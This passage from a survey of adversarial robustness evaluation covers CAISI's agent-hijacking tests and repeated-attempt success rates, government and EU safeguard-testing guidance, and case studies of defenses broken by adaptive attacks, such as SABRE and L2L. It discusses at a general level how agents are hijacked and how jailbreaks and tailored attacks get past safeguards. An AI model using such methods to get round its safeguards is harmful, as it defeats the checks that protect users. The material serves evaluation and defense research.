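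The experiment can't show how large the gap usually is, because it covers one model and one benchmark, and CAISI picked a model that looked strong, which left plenty of room for the attack success rate to rise. But someone who had read only the first figure would have thought the agent resisted about nine hijacks in ten, when it resisted about two in ten. A 2025 re-evaluation of twelve language-model defenses, covered in a later section, also found that tailored attacks did far better than those in the original tests.

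CAISI also made 25 attempts at each attack on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% across 25 attempts. If every attack had had a 57% chance each time, 25 attempts would have succeeded almost always, by the formula above. So some attacks must have failed nearly every time, while others succeeded easily. Developers therefore have to measure the risk from repeated attacks, because they can't calculate it from a single-attempt average. CAISI also recommends reporting results for each task, since a low success rate on mass data theft may matter more than a high one on harmless emails.

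CAISI concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive, and it published its improvements to AgentDojo so that others could use them. Its post is technical advice that nobody is required to follow.

### The UK institute's five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, introduces the guidance closest to a checklist for misuse safeguards, meaning those that stop users from getting harmful help. It sets out five steps:

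1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which threat actors and under what assumptions. A company can turn a usage rule, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop people with access from getting harmful output, some stop the wrong people from getting access, and some keep the others working over time.
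3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient. This may include red-teaming of the whole system or its parts, tests on existing collections of prompts, and automated attacks that use AI. Third parties should collect the evidence or assess what the developer collected.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the requirements are met, and share this justification with outsiders for criticism.

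The 2019 checklist covers how to run an experiment, while the UK steps are much closer to an outline of an assurance argument, starting with the claim and ending with a judgement about sufficiency. An accompanying template turns the principles into questions for developers. Acceptable evidence includes red-teaming and prompts from an existing collection, though the CAISI figures show how much results can differ between fixed and tailored attacks. A developer could formally complete all five steps while using a weak attack at the third.

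UK AISI encourages developers to use the principles but cannot require them to. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which it published later, presents an example safety case based on how much effort an attacker needs to evade the safeguards.

### American and international documents

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST numbers AI 100-2, provides the standard American vocabulary for attacks on AI. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and discusses the limits of existing defenses. Staff from the UK and US institutes helped write it. The report helps developers write threat models that others will interpret the same way, but it is a taxonomy without a test procedure, so it gives them little to comply with. NIST (2025) said it planned to update the report every year, but the March 2025 edition was still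 current in autumn 2026.

Before it became CAISI, the US institute also wrote guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft, which the institute issued for comment.

In July 2026 an international network of government institutes, whose members include the United States, the UK, Kenya and Singapore, completed its first guidance on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes it. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, keeping evaluations comparable, tracking results, and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Elicitation resembles adaptive attack in that the evaluator keeps revising the method to suit the model. Unlike a safeguard test,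 though, it measures what a model can do rather than whether people can get it to do so against its developer's wishes.

The Canadian institute has separately argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible but withhold sensitive details, including what they learn about jailbreaks. This is reasonable, since a working jailbreak is more useful to criminals than an altered image that fools a classifier. But it conflicts with the 2019 advice to publish the attack code, and it means readers may have to trust someone else's word that an attack was strong.

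*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that companies report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how the models perform once the safeguards are bypassed. It also recommends a separate report for each major way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers. These are proposals, and they concern only biological misuse. The UK institute's October 2026 post on technical best practice for leading developers is partly about practices that still have to be developed.

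### The European rules

Of the documents in this section, only the EU's AI Act is law. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider can show that it meets the Act's requirements by following the voluntary Code or in some other appropriate way. The rules for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or recall them were due to start a year later.

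The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. They commit to using at least the state of the art in assessing and reducing these risks, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed checklist, that it goes out of date, but somebody has to decide what the state of the art is.

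Several of the Code's provisions correspond to items on the image checklist. ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, notes in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that signatories must develop scenarios of how each systemic risk could occur in the real world. The four risks that need particular attention are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These scenarios serve part of the purpose of a threat model.

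The Code's elicitation requirement comes closest to requiring a strong attack. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. Examples include fine-tuning the model, giving it tools and allowing it more computing time. The aim is mainly to avoid underestimating what the model can do, so a developer could meet the requirement without tailoring an attack to a particular filter.

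The Code also requires independent external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, which apply when the developer has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and adequate access, which may include the model's gradients, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. That would give them the white-box access that image researchers assumed, along with the control model described above.

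Once it applies, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but does not specify how to test those measures. The Act leaves those details to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give anyone who follows them a legal presumption of compliance. The European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for writing these standards.

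Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, published AIC4 in 2021, a catalogue of criteria for cloud services that use machine learning. The criteria include security and robustness, and an independent auditor checks whether the provider meets them. The audit is voluntary. AIC4 is older than ChatGPT, so the BSI didn't write it with today's jailbreaks in mind.

### How the documents compare

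The table compares the main provisions of these documents with the 2019 checklist. A dash means that a document's main provisions omit the point, though its detailed text may mention it.

The convergence column has the fewest entries. Nobody has an equivalent of PGD's flattening curve for a team of people inventing new approaches. Such a team could record the hours between discoveries and stop when the gaps grow long, but long gaps may only show that the team has run out of ideas. In 2026 the UK institute released optstop, a tool that ends a test when its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing time, but an evaluator can measure a weak attack's success rate precisely and still know little about a stronger attack.

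| Document and its force | Threat model | Tailored attack | Stated attacker effort | Convergence or stopping rule | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, image checklist (advice) | Yes | Yes | Full attack settings | Yes | Encourages later re-evaluation |
| UK AISI, safeguard principles (voluntary) | Yes, with threat actors and assumptions | Red-teaming is one kind of evidence | — | — | Yes, to gather or assess evidence |
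| CAISI, hijacking post (advice) | Hijacking scenarios | Yes | Repeated attempts | — | — |
| Vassilev and colleagues, taxonomy (reference) | Supplies the terms | — | — | — | — |
| UK AISI, summary of the network's guidance (advice) | Evaluation objectives | Repeatedly revised elicitation | — | — | Written for third parties |
| GovAI, biological safeguards (proposal) | Different threat actors | — | How easily safeguards can be bypassed | — | — |
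| *Code of Practice for GPAI* (voluntary way to meet a legal duty) | Scenarios for each systemic risk | State-of-the-art elicitation | Matched to likely misusers | — | Yes, with two exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 15 (law, for high-risk systems) | — | — | — | — | — |

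## How can anyone tell whether an evaluation complied?

A developer who cites a checklist claims that the evaluation met its items, and someone has to judge that claim as well as the robustness figure. Compliance is nominal if the developer says that the evaluation met an item, and substantive if an informed auditor with the code would agree. The two differ little on simple items, such as reporting clean accuracy, which anyone can check by reading the paper. They differ most on the adaptive attack, because a developer may sincerely believe that a standard attack was adaptive.

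### Developers who filled in the checklist themselves

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defense named L2L ("learning to learn") and answered the 2019 checklist in an appendix. L2L is a form of adversarial training. Instead of using PGD, the usual method, to make the altered training images, it trains a second network to make them while the classifier learns to resist them. Only the classifier remains at test time, so L2L has no cleaning step or detector that could interfere with an attack.

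On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8 brightness levels, the better version of L2L kept 54% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues also combined L2L with adversarial interpolation training, Zhang and Xu's existing method, which shifts each training image, inside the network, away from another randomly chosen image. The combination kept between 73% and 81% accuracy, depending on the attack.

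Jiang and colleagues write that they verified every item on the checklist. Their appendix has fifteen entries, most of them a line or two long. About ten would satisfy a careful reader. For example, it is true that L2L has no random components and that the paper reports clean accuracy. The other five are more doubtful.

Under "threat model", they write that L2L has no detector and no denoiser, doesn't rely on masked gradients and has no knowledge of the attack. This describes the defense, but the item is about the attacker. In the main text, they do give the budget and allow the attacker access to all the model's parameters, so an auditor might still pass the item. But their answer suggests they read the item as a question about whether L2L shared any features with defenses that had already failed.

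The L2L paper lists three "adaptive attacks": PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack (a general-purpose gradient attack from 2017) and L2L's own attacking network. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack are older than L2L, so nobody designed them to exploit its weaknesses. The attacking network comes closer to being adaptive because it learned to fool this particular classifier. But the classifier trained throughout to resist that network, so L2L was better prepared for this attack than for any other.

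Another item is for developers to verify that adaptive attacks beat all others. For this item, the appendix refers to the paper's results, which include a counterexample. One version of L2L kept 49.7% accuracy against its own attacking network but only 47.7% against PGD with 100 steps.

For its gradient-free attack, the L2L evaluation used 100,000 random changes to each image. That meets the checklist's separate request for a random-noise test, but it is a very weak way to look for gradient masking. The better version of L2L kept 83% accuracy against it, close to its clean accuracy of 85%. The transfer attacks are more useful evidence and were weaker than the white-box attacks, but the evaluation included them only for versions of L2L trained with a smaller attacking network.

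The paper's evidence for convergence is a set of plots for models trained without interpolation on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 categories. For the combination with the highest claimed accuracy, the paper gives results only at 20 and 100 steps, and accuracy was still falling slightly between them. Every PGD run also started within 0.0001 of the original image, about one three-hundredth of the budget, so the five repeat runs all began from practically the same place.

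Croce and Hein published two lists of re-evaluated defenses, but neither includes L2L, so they neither confirm nor overturn its figures. However, Croce and Hein tested Zhang and Xu's interpolation training, which L2L's highest figures depend on. Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7% accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced it to 36.5%. The version of PGD with the standard loss reduced accuracy only to 71%, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 67%. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is one of the checklist's warning signs, and the random noise that Jiang and colleagues used is far too weak to reveal it.

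None of the 28 non-randomized CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at about this budget reached 60% accuracy under AutoAttack. A figure of 73% or more for L2L is therefore hard to believe, although the attacking network may have added some real robustness. The lower figures for L2L without interpolation training are much more plausible.

*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) later appeared at a machine-learning conference, and the code that Jiang and colleagues released includes scripts for PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. An auditor can rerun those scripts, but that would only confirm the numbers in the tables. The doubts about the checklist answers come mostly from which attacks the developers chose.

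### SABRE, a defense that failed four times

SABRE is a defense that cleans up each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted it for 2024. Its developers reported that when attacks on CIFAR-10 could change each color value by up to 8 out of 255, the best ones succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defense. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced SABRE's accuracy to zero by changing one line of the evaluation code.

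Even without the code, a reader could see that something was wrong. On a speech-recognition task, SABRE classified 83.6% of ordinary inputs correctly and 95.7% under a 20-step PGD attack, so the attack apparently made it more accurate. The paper also reported 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which the grey-image argument rules out. If the task had ten equally common categories, the attack must have missed an existing adversarial example on at least 82 of every 100 images.

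Carlini lists seven departures from the 2019 checklist, including no gradient-free attack, no random-noise test and a 100-step PGD attack that did worse than a one-step attack. The developers also set up their comparison incorrectly, reporting about 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when the correct figure is over 90%. This made SABRE look like a much bigger improvement than it was.

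The developers wrote that SABRE was practically as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but they hadn't designed any attack against it. They told Carlini that they understood an adaptive attack as one that picks the best of several existing attacks for each input. In practice, their claim meant that AutoAttack had done no better than PGD. They said that designing an attack specifically for SABRE was outside the paper's scope. They knew that Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net, a similar defense to which they compared SABRE, but they didn't try that attack on SABRE.

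After each break, the developers released new code. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

| Release | What the developers had changed | Why their attack failed | What Carlini changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing; this was the code released with the paper | The evaluation replaced a usable gradient with a poor estimate | Removed the estimate | 0% |
| Second | Added a rounding step that the paper doesn't mention | The step's gradient pointed away from adversarial examples | Added an estimate for the rounding step | 0%, on a model that Carlini trained |
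| Third, late May 2024 | Revised about 300 lines and rounded values to eight levels | The gradient was zero everywhere | Left the rounding out during the search | 0% |
| Fourth, 4 June 2024 | Removed all rounding | PGD's steps raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of the steps | 4% |

The rounding did give some protection on MNIST, where the second release turned every pixel black or white. Carlini's attack succeeded on 21% of those images. But a 2017 paper had reported a 13% success rate for attacks on black-and-white rounding alone, so SABRE seems to have made the rounding less effective.

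The first bug shows why an auditor needs to understand the code. The poor estimate came from ignoring the cleaning step when computing the gradient, a trick from Athalye and colleagues. The checklist recommends this kind of approximation for steps without a usable gradient, but SABRE's cleaning step had one, so the trick weakened the attack. An auditor who checked only whether the developers had used the recommended technique would have marked the item as satisfied.

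The later releases make it unclear which system the evaluation tested. The developers first told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of SABRE that they had left out by accident. They later said that the fourth release, without rounding, matched the original experiments. Carlini ran the developers' PGD evaluation on that release and got 100% accuracy, but the paper had reported 93%. An auditor can't establish substantive compliance if nobody can identify the code that produced the published numbers.

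The developers disputed several of these criticisms. They said they had included ablations in an appendix, and that gradient-free attacks fell outside their threat model, which covered only attackers who use gradients. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, which is surely right. The developers accepted the theory showing that their figure at a budget of 0.5 was impossible, but replied that it doesn't guarantee any attack would find the right changes. This is true, but it amounts to conceding that the figure measured the weakness of their attack.

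### Planting an adversarial example to see whether the attack finds it

So far, judging compliance has meant reading what developers wrote and deciding whether to believe it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test that somebody has to run. They change the defended classifier slightly so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then check whether the evaluation's own attack finds it. The method, which they call the binarization test, works on one image at a time:

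1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, which turns the network's internal representation into a decision.
2. Make random altered copies of the image. Some stay well inside the budget, and others lie exactly at its edge. With a budget of 8 levels, the inner copies might stay within 4.
3. Train a new last layer with only two possible answers, "inner" and "edge", until it sorts all of these copies correctly. If it can't, skip the image.
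4. The new classifier labels the original image "inner", and every edge copy is now an adversarial example within the budget.
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. They also rescale the new layer so that its outputs cover the same range as the old layer's, because very large or small outputs can make a weak attack fail.

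The binarization test, unlike the grey-image argument, has a known answer at the budget in the developer's claim. If an attack fails the test, it hasn't been shown to find adversarial examples at that budget, so its failure to break the real defense is weak evidence of robustness.

The test can also be too easy, so Zimmermann and colleagues run a random attack with about as many guesses as the real attack has steps. If 1% of the changes within the budget fool the new classifier, a hundred random guesses will probably find one. For those guesses to succeed less than 5% of the time, the share has to be under about 0.05%. Testers can make the test harder by training the new layer on more inner copies or by moving its decision boundary closer to the edge copies.

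They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random guessing does much worse. This leaves the tester some discretion. A developer who stopped at a version that random guessing nearly passed could report a perfect score that meant very little, so the score for random guessing should always appear next to it.

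Defenses with a detector need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted adversarial examples. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything on the new task. In the second version, the attack must instead find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

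### What the test caught and what it missed

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on thirteen peer-reviewed defenses, eleven of which other researchers had already broken. The original evaluations of eleven of the thirteen failed the test.

The two defenses that had not yet been broken are the most persuasive cases because nobody knew beforehand whether their evaluations were sound. In the original evaluation of one, Sarkar and colleagues' defense, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. A setting that should have been fixed during testing kept changing the network while the attack ran. When Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the setting and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the example every time, and the defense's accuracy fell from a reported 60% to at most 1%.

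The other, by Yang and colleagues, had a detector that the original attack ignored. That attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions of the test. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from whatever label the classifier had given it, even if that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't reveal this kind of bug because its modified classifier always starts with the right answer. The other evaluation passed because random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

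They also tested the stronger attacks that had broken the thirteen defenses, and four of those still failed the test. One of the four was AutoAttack's attack on Zhang and Xu's interpolation training, so the 36.5% figure for that method may be too high. That makes L2L's much higher figures look even less likely.

A good evaluation must pass the test, but passing isn't sufficient because the planted adversarial examples come from random points, and real ones may be harder to reach. Defenses with an unusual last layer also need their own version of the test, which may be hard or impossible to build.

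A similar test seems possible for language models. A developer could secretly add a weakness to a chatbot's safeguards, such as a type of request that the filter lets through, and see whether the red team finds it. Missing it would be strong evidence that the red team's attack was too weak, but finding it would be harder to interpret, since a planted weakness may be easier to find than existing ones. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only defenses with a perturbation budget, so it is unknown how well the idea would work for chatbots.

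### Watching the attack while it runs

Another approach is to examine the attack, rather than the defense, for signs of trouble. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) divides failures into those caused by the shape of the loss, as when masked gradients give the attack no useful direction to follow, and those caused by how the attack searches. For each failure, it proposes a remedy and an indicator that a program can compute.

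One search failure occurs because many versions of PGD return only the final image. If the image at step 30 fools the classifier but the image at step 100 doesn't, the program reports a failure and discards the successful example. The indicator for this failure is 1 if the final image isn't adversarial but an earlier one was, and 0 otherwise.

Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for making adversarial examples. AutoAttack has a related problem. When it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image, which can spoil an evaluation that reuses its output in a transfer attack. A developer could choose sensible settings, describe them fully and use a well-known library, and still get an inflated accuracy. A reviewer would be unlikely to discover this from the checklist answers or the paper.

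These indicators take less work than the binarization test because they need no new classifier, and they often suggest what to fix. But they detect only the kinds of failure that someone has already described, and they apply to gradient-based attacks. The binarization test works for any kind of attack, though it doesn't show why the attack failed.

Since September 2021, AutoAttack has included automatic checks for cases where its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient (Croce and Hein, 2020, *AutoAttack*, software page). RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack has flagged a possible overestimate of robustness. In a private evaluation, only the developer may see such a warning, so an auditor should ask for the program's complete output.

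Croce and Hein's page also lists 42 CIFAR-10 models, at about the usual budget, whose developers had reported a robust accuracy. For 13 of them, the reported figure is within 0.1 percentage points of AutoAttack's, probably in most cases because the developers had run AutoAttack themselves. At the other extreme, one model had a reported accuracy of 71% but only 1% under AutoAttack. A close match shows that the developers ran AutoAttack correctly, but a better attack may still exist.

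### A language model as auditor

Carlini gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the SABRE paper, and asked it for one thing that suggested a flawed evaluation. GPT-4 correctly identified both the impossible accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack.

This shows that the model could apply a checklist item to a result it was given. But Carlini told it which paragraph or figure to focus on, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have found the problems unaided. He also doesn't report giving it sound evaluations, which would have shown how often it raises false alarms. The model never saw the code that contained the bugs.

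SABRE's developers objected that language models get facts wrong and that their inputs bias their answers. This is a good reason to check a model's verdict before accepting it, but it doesn't affect these two findings, which Carlini checked and any reader can check too. An AI auditor that produces a working attack would be easier to trust than one that only gives an opinion, because others can run the attack.

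### How often the judges get it wrong

L2L and SABRE are only two cases, and they attracted attention because of their claims, so they can't be used to calculate a proper error rate for developers. Jiang and colleagues answered every question they listed and got perhaps a third of the answers wrong or half right. SABRE's developers made a false statement about adaptive attacks, apparently because they understood the term differently. Both failed on the adaptive-attack item, which is the one that someone making an assurance argument would most want to rely on.

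Acceptance at a good conference is weak evidence that anyone checked the evaluation against the list. Reviewers accepted SABRE even though its impossible results were printed in the paper, and Carlini notes that the same conference had accepted another defense with clear signs of a flawed evaluation a year earlier. Reviewers also accepted all thirteen defenses in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, but papers rejected for poor evaluations never entered that sample, so the share of flawed evaluations that reviewers catch is unknown.

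The binarization test has the best record, having caught 11 of 13 flawed evaluations. Even if those 13 were a random sample, which they weren't, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate because all 13 defenses turned out to be much weaker than reported, so the study never tried the test on a sound evaluation of a strong defense. Four stronger attacks also failed the test, but these may not be false alarms, since each attack could probably still be improved.

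The informed auditor in the definition of substantive compliance can be wrong too, and few people do these audits. Carlini is first author of the checklist, wrote the SABRE critique and co-authored both the binarization test and the attack indicators. Others might judge an item such as the ablation study differently, as SABRE's developers did. An auditor who concludes that an evaluation failed can prove it by producing adversarial examples, but one who concludes that it complied has no comparable proof. Carlini sent a set of adversarial examples to SABRE's developers, who didn't check them despite several requests.

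## Why did evaluations that used adaptive attacks still fail?

SABRE's developers never designed an attack against their own defense, which is enough to explain their result. Other developers did adapt their attacks, or at least followed much of the published advice, and still reported robustness figures that were far too high. Tramèr and colleagues describe each of their thirteen re-evaluations in enough detail to show what went wrong, and work on newer image defenses adds cases from after the 2019 and 2020 guidance was widely known. For an assurance argument, it matters whether a strict auditor using the 2019 checklist would have caught each flaw, and whether they could have done so from the paper alone or would have needed the code. Because we judge this in hindsight, we probably overestimate what the auditor would have caught.

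### A good technique aimed at the wrong goal

The Odds are Odd is a detector that Roth and colleagues published in 2019. It adds random noise to each submitted image and measures how far the classifier's scores move. Let *z_y* be the score of the label the classifier chose and *z_i* the score of some other label. The detector adds two terms:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{average}_{\text{noise}}\,(z_i - z_y)}_{\text{on noisy copies of the image}} \;+\; \underbrace{(z_y - z_i)}_{\text{on the image as submitted}}$$

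The defense rejects an image if adding noise shrinks the predicted label's lead over any other label by too much. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 6 points on an ordinary photograph and by 5 points after noise. The lead shrinks by 1 point. If an adversarial image gives "dog" a lead of 20 points that falls to 8 after noise, the lead shrinks by 12.

Standard attacks produce abnormal sums for different reasons. PGD makes the classifier as confident as it can, which inflates the term for the submitted image. Attacks that minimize the change to the image stop just across the border between two labels, where noise easily changes the label back, which inflates the noise term. Roth and colleagues adapted their attack by averaging PGD over the noise, as the checklist advises for randomized defenses, but this fixed only the noise term because PGD was still maximizing confidence. They reported that the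 detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels.

Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a small change that gave the attacked image the same scores as an ordinary image from another category. The detector caught 17% of the attacked images when it used one source of noise, and 10% when it used ten. Once the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and the attack fooled the classifier every time.

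A strict auditor would probably have passed this evaluation, because the attackers knew the defense, attacked all of it and averaged over its randomness. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear red flags in the paper, though they add that it reported little beyond the detection rates, which could be a warning. An auditor might have asked for more diagnostics, but to show that the attack was wrong they would have had to find a better one.

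A defense by Yin and colleagues failed in a similar way. It trains one detector for each category. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and that label's detector accepts or rejects the image. The developers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the wrong categories' detectors. But if the classifier picks "dog", only the dog detector matters, so raising the cat detector's score wastes the budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong label at a time, steered the classifier to it, and then raised that label's detector score. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In another version, which uses only the detectors, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

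They wrote that Yin and colleagues "seemed to have done everything right", and they had initially expected the defense to survive. A careful reader could have examined the flawed formula, but the only item in the 2019 list that would have directed an auditor to it was the brief advice to change the loss function as appropriate.

### An attack that stopped too early

Ensemble Diversity, which Pang and colleagues published in 2019, trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong labels. A change that fools one network should then be less likely to fool the others. The defense changes only the training, so standard gradient attacks on the whole ensemble were a reasonable choice. With pixel changes limited to 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

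The developers reported results for many attacks, but three of these were PGD and two close variants, all run for only ten steps with a step size of one tenth of the perturbation budget. From the original image, a pixel value can reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues started from the developers' code and improved the attack in stages.

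| Change to the attack, added to those above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three tries per image | 7% |
| A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original | 5% |
| A few repeats of that attack | 0% |

An auditor could have caught this from the paper, which gave the number of steps. The paper also reported that, at a budget of 0.02, the ensemble did better than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% against 27.8%), which should have raised doubts.

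The table also shows a limit of the convergence check. Going beyond 250 steps did not change the result, so an evaluation that stopped there would have passed the doubling test and reported 10% robust accuracy for a defense whose true figure was 0%.

### A failed sanity check, read as a pass

Verma and Swami's defense, also from 2019, gives each category a code word made of zeros and ones. Separate networks each predict one digit, and the defense picks the category whose code word is closest to the predictions. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8 levels.

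Verma and Swami also ran the test with larger budgets. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy was still nearly 40%. By the grey-image argument, the attack must have missed adversarial examples on almost 30 of every 100 images. But because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew, they called the plot crucial evidence that the defense did not rely on gradient masking.

The evaluation failed because rounding errors in the code ruined the attack's gradient. The defense squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1 and took a logarithm, and the attack's loss function then took another. Some of these operations cancel out mathematically, but not when a computer rounds the results. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and used a more stable loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then aimed at each of the nine wrong labels in turn, from five random starting points each,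 and kept any successful input found along the way, which brought accuracy below 5%.

An auditor could have rejected this evaluation by doing simple arithmetic on the paper's numbers, and would have needed the code only to find out why the attack failed. A record that the developers had run the large-budget test would still have been true.

### A missing kind of attack

The k-winners-take-all defense, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, is designed to make gradients useless. Its developers, Xiao and colleagues, therefore also tried a transfer attack, using adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network. They called this the strongest attack that doesn't use the defended model's gradients.

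Tramèr and colleagues explain that two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if their training started from different random values, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can therefore rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Xiao and colleagues had claimed 50.0% for the adversarially trained version of their defense that Tramèr and colleagues tested (Croce and Hein list the claim as 52%).

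The evaluation included no attack that queries the defended model directly and uses its outputs to improve. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near an ordinary image, they found many small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. A gradient describes the loss only on the plateau where it is computed, so at each step their attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image to estimate the broader slope. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the defense.

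A reader could have caught this failure from the paper alone. The evaluation used no gradient-free attack, ran only 20 to 40 steps with no restarts, and did not plot accuracy against budget. The 2019 list covers all of these.

### Mistakes inside the adaptive attack

Some developers chose a suitable attack but implemented it badly. Mixup Inference, by another team led by Pang, blends each input with other images in a 60/40 ratio and averages the classifier's scores over several random blends. An attack on such a defense should average the gradient over many blends at every step. The developers instead ran several weak PGD attacks and averaged the resulting images. They reported about 57% accuracy under this attack. A correct version reduced accuracy to 43.9%, about what the underlying model achieved without blending (42.5%).

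The paper's main text described the flawed method, its appendix described something close to the right one, and only the code showed which one the developers had run. The paper might still have made an auditor suspicious, because an attacker who knew about the defense did only about 6 points better than one who didn't.

The evaluation of a detector by Hu and colleagues failed because of a simpler bug. The developers' version of PGD scaled its steps by the size of the gradient instead of keeping them fixed, so the steps could be close to zero when the classifier was confident. The paper's results hinted at a problem. Attacks using two loss functions that normally give results within a few points of each other succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, but the cause was visible only in the code. A simple new attack then reduced accuracy to 0% without triggering the detector.

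Re-evaluators make mistakes too. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defense, gives a classifier the same image at several resolutions with random noise, then combines predictions from several of the network's layers through an unusual voting rule. Its developers had one persuasive piece of evidence besides its accuracy. When they attacked a blank image to make the classifier label it a cat, cat-like features appeared in the image, which often happens with models that really are robust.

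In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with the developers' code and measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, consistent with the developers' published results. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54%. They then replaced the voting rule with a simple average, found adversarial examples for that easier version, and used them against the real defense, which lowered accuracy to 33%. Averaging over the randomness brought it to 28%, and more steps with a different loss brought it to 11%.

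The first version of "Evaluating the Robustness of the 'Ensemble Everything Everywhere' Defense" had a serious bug. The attack ran in stages and measured the budget at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final changes could be ten times larger than the budget allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the error, which the evaluation team had missed even though it included Carlini and Tramèr. The team now recommends saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program, which would catch this kind of bug however complicated the attack is.

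An auditor with only the paper would have faulted the original evaluation for relying on a standard attack against a defense with a lot of randomness. With the code, the auditor could also have run the binarization test, although that test came after the 2019 list. Zhang and colleagues found that the original attack passed the test on only 60% of images, short of the required 95%.

### Diffusion purification, 2022 to 2025

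DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to clean up images before a classifier labels them. It adds enough random noise to mask small changes, then has the model remove the noise in small steps, often around a hundred.

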